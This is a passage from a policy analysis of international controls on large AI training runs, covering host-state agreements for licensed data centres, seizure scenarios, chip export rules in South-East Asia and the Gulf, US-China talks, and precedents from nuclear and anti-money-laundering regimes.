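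Employees' willingness to talk matters as much as the formal terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would reduce what evaluators and whistleblower programmes can learn. Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

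### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump presented on 29 September extends a weaker version of the same idea to more companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. They promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

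Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest steps to carry out the accord. Both had promised embedded evaluators before it existed, so it probably deserves little of the credit, although ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. They are also the two signatories that rent most of their computing power, so the companies they rent from already have a record of it. The need for an outside monitor is greater at Google, Meta and xAI, where the company that trains the model also records the computing power used.

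A licensing law could adopt METR's terms at Anthropic, which are employee-like access, no veto and a right to object publicly to redactions, but not let companies choose or pay their own monitors. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors answer to the state and the banks can't choose them. The main regulator of US national banks funds its inspections from fees on all the banks it supervises, much like Gujarat's central pool. Twenty teams of six people, at an illustrative $500,000 a person, would cost $60 million a year, or $3 for each H100-equivalent in the world. Recruiting 120 people with the necessary skills and no ties to the companies would be harder than raising the money.

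## How states could host licensed facilities

A regulator can replace a dishonest monitor or close an operator's site, but it can do little against a host state whose police guard the building. An international agreement on training runs therefore has to settle who controls the facilities. Each member state could keep its own facilities and admit international inspectors, a few host states could run facilities for all members, or members could own a facility jointly. Each arrangement has a precedent in nuclear energy.

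### Three ways to divide control

Keeping facilities under national control would require the least change. Each member's regulator would license the sites on its territory, and an international agency would check that the regulator applied the agreed rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, works roughly this way. The operator or its regulator could stop a training run, but international inspectors could only report violations unless the agreement gave them a veto. Members would not have to share computing capacity, so a country without chips would rent them from another country's cloud firms.

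A government that broke such an agreement would already have the chips, the engineers and the police. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

Concentrating facilities in a few host states would suit members too small to run their own. A joint agency would license the sites and divide the chips among members. The nearest precedent is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel and can't replace it on the market. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides which countries may receive it, and a Kazakh company stores it at a plant in Oskemen. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, but the first uranium didn't arrive until 2019.

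The fuel bank is a better model for how to own licensed data centres than for how to secure them, because a thief would have to enrich its uranium much further to make a bomb, whereas a seized data centre is ready to use.

Sharing chips is fairly simple by comparison. A member with a 5% share of a site with 100,000 H100s could use 5,000 of them all year. At 50% utilisation, a training run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 46 days, so the member could complete seven a year. The member could instead use the whole site for 18 days a year and finish each run in 2.3 days, but then members would have to queue.

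Under joint ownership, members would also share the costs and the management. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did this for uranium enrichment with the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. Their company, Urenco, now belongs in equal thirds to the British state, the Dutch state and two German utilities. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree unanimously on matters such as exports and security. Urenco has a plant in each of the three countries, so no single host controls the whole supply.

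A stake in a plant is worth much less to a state when the plant is in another country. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a multinational enrichment plant in France, and acquired an indirect 10% stake. After the 1979 revolution Iran first cancelled its contracts and later asked for its share of the uranium. France refused to deliver it, and the two countries settled the financial dispute only in 1991.

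Joint ownership also gives more people access to secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the Urenco project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. An engineer at a jointly owned data centre could similarly copy a model's weights.

| Arrangement | Who licenses | Who can stop a job | How members share capacity | What the host could do by force |
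|---|---|---|---|---|
| National facilities with international inspectors | National regulator | Operator and national regulator; inspectors only with a veto | No duty to share; others rent | Expel inspectors and use its own chips, staff and models |
| A few host states serving all members | Joint agency, with the host enforcing local safety law | Joint agency, through the operator | Quotas or booked time | Take chips and models that belong to other members |
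| Jointly owned facility | Board of member governments | Board, or several members whose approval the chips require | In proportion to investment | Take the site, unless other members control essential parts |

The United States and China would probably prefer national facilities, because each could respond to a breach by the other. If one expelled inspectors, the other could restart its own large runs the next day, which would restore the balance between them but not the limit on training. Members without chips could not respond this way, so smaller states have more to gain from joint ownership, provided that the sites are spread over several countries.

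### Belfield's agency and MIRI's coalition

Belfield's plan starts with national regulators. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield contrasts this agency with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield's agency would also monitor individual firms and computing clusters, and might eventually inspect them itself.

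Belfield proposes that states export large shipments of AI chips only to certified countries, just as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Only a few states would have to cooperate, since the most important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost its certificate would fall behind.

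This pressure works over years, so it is a good way to get countries to join and stay. It would do little to stop a host that had already received 100,000 chips and needed them for only a few weeks.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to chip export controls and fear of espionage. He also expects on-site inspections to come late. The IAEA agreed its model terms for inspections about 13 years after its founding, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

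For the largest training runs, Belfield suggests a project jointly owned by the United States, its allies and the main AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries received technology and aircraft according to their contributions. In his own judgement, such a project ranks above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

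The MIRI draft would have the United States and China lead jointly. They would be the initial members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the head of a technical agency and pay for its work. All the council's positive decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the limits on training or cluster size immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

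Scher and colleagues' plan would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before any run above 10²² FLOP. The inspectors could examine the code and data but not remove storage devices. Once training began, the technical agency could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

A French or Indian developer would therefore need consent from both the United States and China for a run that 16 H100s could finish in two weeks. Many governments would find that hard to accept. Scher and colleagues leave the council open to new members and expect other major powers to join only if the terms serve their interests. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a separate arrangement because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency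 and the United States.

The consensus rule could also weaken inspections. The council has to approve short-notice challenge inspections, so if the consensus rule applied to them, either country could block a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI draft would be better with a similar rule, although each country would also have its own intelligence and its inspectors at the training sites.

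The draft allows only coalition members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state that left the coalition would lose that right but might still have the chips, so the other members would have to decide quickly whether to take or disable them.

### How quickly a host could use a seized site

Suppose a host government takes over a site with 100,000 H100s and sends the inspectors home. At 50% utilisation the chips perform 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP after:

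10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

The time falls in proportion to the number of chips.

| H100s seized | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

The other members would have to notice the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out before the run ended. If the agency reported the seizure after one day, members took a week to agree and their response took two weeks to work, the host would have finished 95% of the run in those 22 days. Inspectors therefore need to give warning within a day or two, and members need to agree on most of the response in advance.

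The host's engineers would need time to get their training software working on unfamiliar machines. They could save time by starting from a model stored at the site. If that model had already been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 10²⁶ would take just over two days. If the stored model was already dangerous, the host might not need to train anything, so the weights need at least as much protection as the chips.

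The IAEA sets its detection deadlines by how quickly a state could make a bomb from the missing material. It aims to detect the loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. By the same reasoning, a site with 100,000 H100s needs inspectors on duty every day and a signal that alerts the agency as soon as the inspectors lose access. The MIRI draft suggests placing sites where an inspection team could arrive within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If the state seized the site, its chips would perform 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 hours, more than twice the draft's cap.

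### Making a seized site harder to use

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful model because it aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this increased the time from two or three months to a year. Members of an AI agreement could similarly limit how much a host can seize, or make what it seizes harder to use.

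| Measure | Effect on a seizure of 100,000 H100s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the chips equally among five host states | One host needs 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with its 20,000 chips | Hosts could act together |
| Divide the site into eight groups with slow links between them | About 35 days, if training takes 1.5 times as much computation | Host could install faster links |
| Require chips to receive a new permission code every day | At most 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the chips stop | Host may defeat the mechanism |
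| Require several members to approve each large run | Host can't start a large run alone | Same as for permission codes |
| Keep model weights encrypted, with the keys abroad | Host can't start from the stored models | Weights may be readable while the chips use them |

Dividing the chips among several countries is the most dependable measure, because it doesn't rely on new technology. It gives up some economies of scale, but a site with 20,000 chips is still large enough to pay for full-time inspectors. The total number of chips in a host country matters more than the size of each site. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each in one country would offer little more protection than one site with 100,000, because the government could seize them all and link them.

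Slow connections between groups of chips would give members less than two extra weeks to respond, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the extra computation needed for training at eight sites. That would still be about 50% more time, so slow connections could be worthwhile if they were cheap.

Permission codes would offer the greatest benefit if they worked. Belfield describes a security processor on each chip that slows or stops the chip unless another party regularly sends signed approval. A code that lasted an hour instead of a day would limit the computation possible before it expired to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but a network fault of more than an hour would then halt lawful work. Another version would require several parties to sign before a large run could start.

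Current chips don't have controls that could be relied on if a host state seized a data centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, but it assumes a state that fears the consequences of getting caught. A host that had openly seized a site would no longer have that fear, and its engineers could work on the chips without hiding. The controls would therefore have to be stronger than those the estimate covers, or at least hold long enough for members to respond.

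Members could disable the site themselves. The notes to If Anyone Builds It recommend gathering chips in known places partly because they are easier to destroy there. Scher and colleagues argue that a credible threat to disable a site would deter a host from a breach, and that members could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. Such a threat might work against a small host state, but it is much less credible against a nuclear power, so it offers little protection against a breach by the United States or China.

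### Clauses of a host agreement

A host agreement would put these arrangements into law for a particular site. The chips alone at a site with 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices.

#### Inspectors' access and immunity

Inspectors would need permanent access to the server rooms, meters and job records, and a communication line that the host can't cut without setting off an alarm. Immunity would protect them from arrest or lawsuits over their official work. They would still have to obey local safety rules, and the agency could waive immunity for crimes unconnected with inspection.

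A host state can obstruct inspections by rejecting individual inspectors. IAEA members have the right to do this, and in September 2023 Iran used it to exclude about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. A computing agreement could limit each host to a few refusals a year and require it to approve a reserve list of inspectors in advance. If too few inspectors remained to staff the site, the agency overseeing the agreement would stop large computing jobs until replacements arrived.

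#### Ownership of chips and models

The IAEA owns the uranium it stores in Kazakhstan, and a shared site could follow a similar rule. The agency could own or lease the chips, while a local company ran the building. The customer would keep its model weights, and the agreement would forbid the host from copying them. A customer whose own government hosted the site would need the same protection, since that government might want the model for its army.

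Enrichment plants also show how a host can use equipment without learning how it works. Under a 2005 treaty with Urenco's three founding countries, France received centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", which the supplier installed and maintained. A data centre's security hardware could be supplied under similar terms, with only the agency's staff allowed to open it. This arrangement works less well for ordinary chips, because thousands of people already know how to operate them.

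Under the MIRI draft, large sites stay privately owned, which is cheaper than buying them, but the host state keeps full legal power over the company. At a private site, the agreement would need to bind the host's courts as well as the operator. Otherwise a bankruptcy judge could order the chips sold without consulting the agency.

#### Protection from seizure

The IAEA's general agreement on immunities protects the agency's property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. A computing agency should have the same protection. It would help against courts, tax officials and creditors, who normally obey treaties, but wouldn't stop a government that had decided to break the whole agreement.

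The agreement could define which events count as the host seizing a facility, such as armed entry, the removal of inspectors, or a loss of contact for more than six hours. If one occurred, the agency could withhold permission codes and suspend the host's access to sites elsewhere without waiting for a vote. A short outage might trigger this automatic response by mistake, so the response should include only steps the agency can reverse. Governments should still have to approve sanctions or any use of force.

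#### Power supply

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $53 million a year, less than a tenth of the yearly cost of the chips. A host could demand a much higher price, because owners would pay it rather than leave the chips idle. The agreement should therefore fix a formula for the price, guarantee supply and require notice of planned cuts. Kazakhstan agreed to pay for storage at the fuel bank, including electricity, but few hosts would do the same for a data centre.

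A neighbouring member could also supply the site's main power and cut it off if the host seized the facility. The host might have its own generators, so the agency would need to know how much other power could reach the site.

#### Disputes

Most disagreements would concern ordinary matters, such as whether an inspector may enter a particular room. Technical experts could rule on these within two days, and any disputed job would stay paused until they did. A panel of arbitrators could take months to decide on compensation or the meaning of the agreement, as long as the host couldn't use the chips for unapproved work before the ruling. The MIRI draft provides for dispute resolution partly to keep disagreements from leading to sanctions or force.

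#### Exit

Under the NPT, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its vital interests. North Korea claimed in January 2003 that it needed only one day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before withdrawal was due to take effect. A similar clause in an agreement to host a data centre would be dangerous, since 100,000 H100s could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

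A computing agreement should require the host to stop all large training runs on the day it gives notice of withdrawal. The agency would then remove or destroy the chips and weights before the withdrawal took effect, and compensate the host for any chips it owned. Scher and colleagues propose 14 days' notice of planned chip transfers, with inspectors watching, so the agency would have a procedure for the move. A host that refused to let the chips leave would reveal its intentions before the withdrawal took effect.

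### The Gulf chip agreements

The United States has already arranged for large data centres in other countries, most prominently in the Gulf. In May 2025 it announced a plan with the United Arab Emirates for the Emirati company G42 to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Secretary said American companies would operate the data centres. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to guard against the diversion of US technology.

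In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. The department doesn't seem to have published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies must report or whether inspectors may arrive unannounced.

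These agreements cover part of what a host agreement needs. Washington can withhold further chips, and American operators can refuse or stop jobs on the machines they run. But the public terms set no cap on training runs, and they don't appear to cover what happens to the chips if relations break down. The agreements were meant mainly to keep the chips away from China.

An allocation of 35,000 GB300s has at least as much computing power as 70,000 H100s and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days at 50% utilisation. If the Abu Dhabi campus used its full 5 gigawatts for H100s, it would hold about 5 million of them and reach the same total in 11 hours. At that size, the host's intentions and the controls on the chips matter far more than how quickly inspectors act.

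The Gulf agreements are still the best evidence that a state will accept another's conditions to host advanced chips. But they work through one supplier's export licences, and would be much weaker if China could offer comparable chips with fewer conditions.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

A coalition like MIRI's depends on agreement between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and planned a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). So far they have announced nothing on inspecting data centres or limiting training runs.

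The US–China agenda is narrower. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could help in a seizure or after a false alarm, but it gives neither country the right to visit the other's data centres.

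Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The Chinese account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

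Trump has given mixed signals about going further. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. VOA reports that he rejects any form of "globalist regulation". Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead of China, a goal that is hard to reconcile with a common cap on training runs.

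Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about American restrictions on AI chips. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to extensive on-site inspections of each other's missile facilities until 1987.

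## Countries that stay outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China signed an agreement, most other countries would have to decide whether to join. A country that stayed out could attract developers by letting them train models of any size on its territory, much as some tax havens attract money by not checking closely where it comes from. Something similar has already happened in South-East Asia, where data centres rent chips to Chinese developers who are not allowed to buy them.

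### What a computing haven needs

Suppose that members cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer wants to use ten times as much. To complete the run in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 50% utilisation, it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7.8 million) ≈ 26,000 H100s

At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $800 million. They would draw about 26 megawatts, which many mid-sized states could supply. Malaysia's data centres have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, so the run would use less than 2% of that capacity.

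At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run would earn the site's owner about $111 million, but a developer with no other site to use would probably pay more. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, in which the Beijing developer Moonshot AI rents 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a US licence for sale to China. Bloomberg put the price roughly 350% above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no relationship with the servers' owner. If the figure is right, the site's owner would earn about $500 million from the 90-day run at a similar premium, more than 60% of the price of the chips.

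The site would need technicians to replace failed parts and engineers to keep a large cluster running. The customer could supply the training software and operate it from abroad. Training needs little connection to the outside world. A 2,000-gigabyte model takes less than half an hour to download over a link of 10 gigabits per second, and the developer could bring its training data on drives. Cutting the country's internet links would do little to stop the run, but would make it harder to sell the finished model's services from there.

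Developers that train in a haven may find it harder to attract customers than engineers. A developer that sells mainly to companies in member states could lose that business by training in a haven. A firm that member states already exclude from their markets has less business to lose, and a government training a model for its army has almost none.

Investigators could probably find a site with 26,000 chips in a non-member country, because the country has no need to hide it. Other countries would have no right to send inspectors, so they could act only on the site's suppliers, its customers and the models it produces.

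### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Until November 2026, Chinese companies seemed free to rent abroad the Nvidia chips they could not buy. Trade figures suggest that many did, though some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told the Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2025 gives a similar share (18%), but that figure is based on where customers receive their invoices, and less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped to Singapore.

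About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported by The Straits Times. Much of that capacity runs ordinary cloud services, but if only a twentieth of the Chinese half powered AI chips, it would be 35 megawatts, enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips, and operators did not have to tell the government who their users were. Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

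#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. At 2025 prices, $4.8 billion would buy about 150,000 H100s, nearly six times as many as the run above needs.

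American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

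Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This is a lower standard than proof that they diverted chips. One of the seven, Apex, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had lent money to Megaspeed through its Malaysian arm. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

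#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Soon afterwards Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of copying an Anthropic model through large-scale distillation. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless, according to a Thai news report, MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI* (2026).

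Fedasiuk said that Moonshot had trained K3 in Thailand and attributed the claim to the White House, but Kratsios did not say this. The technology news site The Information gave another account, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. According to that account, Moonshot combined chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough, and its engineers improved the connections between the data centres. Chinese cloud providers also have sites abroad, so both accounts could be partly right.

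| Claim | Source | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent computing power in South-East Asia on a large scale | Industry, lawyers and US officials | Widely accepted, but the amount is an estimate |
| Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips | Press reports | Accounts range from $4.8 billion to $12 billion |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Suspicion of US investigators | Alleged; the company denies it |
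| Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand | Kratsios | Alleged; he published no evidence with the claim |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand | Fedasiuk | Goes further than the White House statement |

Moonshot apparently looked to Europe for chips after the Thai accusation. *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* (UA.News) reports that, according to CNBC's sources, the company had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips there, mainly to run finished models. One source placed those talks after the White House statement. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 would equal about 18,000 H100s, or 70% of what the 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. Pressure on one country can therefore move demand to another, even one with strict laws of its own.

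### What the November 2026 rule asks of countries

BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Officials consider how well a country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with US enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of a licence by tightening its rules.

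The list leaves out Norway and South Africa, which The Information had earlier reported it would include, as The Tech Portal notes. Fedasiuk describes the four Asian countries as hubs for chips that go to China or that Chinese laboratories rent. He is less sure about Brazil, but points to its growing computing industry and looser rules on disclosing who runs a business. The separate limit on supplying Chinese companies applies worldwide, so a data centre in Norway still needs a licence to rent them more than about 760 H100s.

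Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers file the required reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It hasn't defined how much evasion a government may miss before BIS considers it tolerated.

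#### How governments responded

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government promised to tell data centres not to host or serve blacklisted firms. Since July 2025, it had required permits for American AI chips leaving the country.

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, around 270 times the $111 million rent from the run above. The bank CIMB estimates that the US restrictions would cut the country's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in its worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. It would make little sense for Malaysia to risk that investment for a single illegal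 run, but losing half of its customers would seriously hurt the industry, and some operators would be tempted to conceal those customers.

Malaysia also doesn't yet have the information to enforce the American rule. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told The Star that his ministry had no details from operators about customers based in China. He plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import, but only for chips under US export controls. Depending on how Malaysia reads those controls, that could leave out chips made in China. A cap on training runs would require data centres to declare every chip, whoever made it.

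The two governments also disagree about who should check chip buyers. Johari wants the United States to investigate them and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He said he had seen no documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. Singapore said it received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. A government can hardly police buyers if it isn't told which ones are suspected.

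China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry suggested that China might retaliate, as The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports.

### Measures against a haven

#### Chips, parts and service

Withholding chips is most effective before a country has a large stock of them. The US rule already makes some supply conditional. Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies. An agreement could similarly supply chips only to non-members that apply the same cap and let inspectors check the sites.

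After chips are delivered, the main tool is refusing spare parts and repairs. Blacklisting may make it harder for Megaspeed to replace equipment, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. But a stock of chips wears out slowly. The table uses the illustrative loss rates from the earlier example of hidden chips.

| Time without new parts | H100s left at 10% loss a year | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s left at 25% loss a year | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
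|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26,000 | 90 days | 26,000 | 90 days |
| 1 year | 23,400 | 100 days | 19,500 | 120 days |
| 2 years | 21,100 | 111 days | 14,600 | 160 days |
| 4 years | 17,100 | 137 days | 8,200 | 284 days |

Even after two years at the higher rate, the site could carry out two such runs a year. Refusing to supply parts mainly stops a haven from growing, so members bound by a fixed cap would need to act before the chips arrived.

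A supplier state also has to apply its own conditions consistently. According to records that Lau and colleagues describe, the US government had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, more than thirty times the number in the example, while it was investigating chip smuggling in South-East Asia. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending the H200s. An agreement between several supplier states would be harder still, because each could gain sales by being more lenient than the others.

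#### Customers and finished models

Member countries could ban their companies from training above the cap abroad, and auditors would have a fair chance of noticing a $111 million payment to a foreign data centre. But a developer could instead fund an independent laboratory in a country outside the agreement and receive the weights later, so the ban would have to cover anyone who pays for a run above the cap or knowingly receives the resulting model. The ban would not bind a Chinese or Russian company if its government had also stayed out.

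Companies in countries outside the agreement may still want to sell to members. A member could refuse to let any company sell a large model without an approval record showing where the model was trained and with how much computation. Developers that rely on foreign customers would then have a reason to train in a licensed facility. The restriction is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. Members could stop large cloud firms from hosting such a model but would struggle to remove copies from private servers. They would also have no influence over a model made for a foreign army.

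#### Benefits for joining

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions with help for poorer members. From 1990 its members stopped importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and a fund that began work in 1991 has since paid more than $4 billion towards replacing them in developing countries. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. But chemical companies had found affordable substitutes, so joining didn't require a country to give up refrigeration. A computing agreement would require members to give up very large training runs, which have no substitute, so it would have to offer something that non-members couldn't easily get, such as guaranteed time on licensed chips.

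| Measure | Where it works best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional chip supply | Countries without a large stock | Another supplier may sell without conditions |
| Refusing parts and service | Sites that want to expand | Existing chips keep working for years |
| Ban on members training abroad | Developers with assets in member states | Firms from other non-members |
| Limits on selling models trained outside | Developers that need foreign customers | Downloadable weights; military models |
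| Benefits for joining | States that want computing power but can't afford a site | States that want models above the cap |

### What money-laundering lists achieve

The closest precedent for naming countries with weak controls is the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering. A country on this list has promised to fix weaknesses in its system and reports on its progress. The pressure comes mostly from banks and investors, who treat the country as riskier, and the FATF itself imposes no fines.

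In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was put on the list. Countries that end up on the list may have been losing investment anyway, so Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of many economic variables to control for. That makes the estimate more credible, though it can't rule out every other cause.

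A 2016 Center for Global Development paper by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined payment messages between banks and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the payments study suggests that a listing leaves most ordinary business intact.

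Governments seem to respond to being listed by passing new laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable countries, and traced much of this to market pressure. By late 2024 the FATF had publicly named a little over 100 countries and territories, and about 80 of them had completed the required reforms and left the process. These figures reflect laws and procedures that assessors accepted, but firms in countries with good rules may still skip the checks, as the experiment with company formation firms showed.

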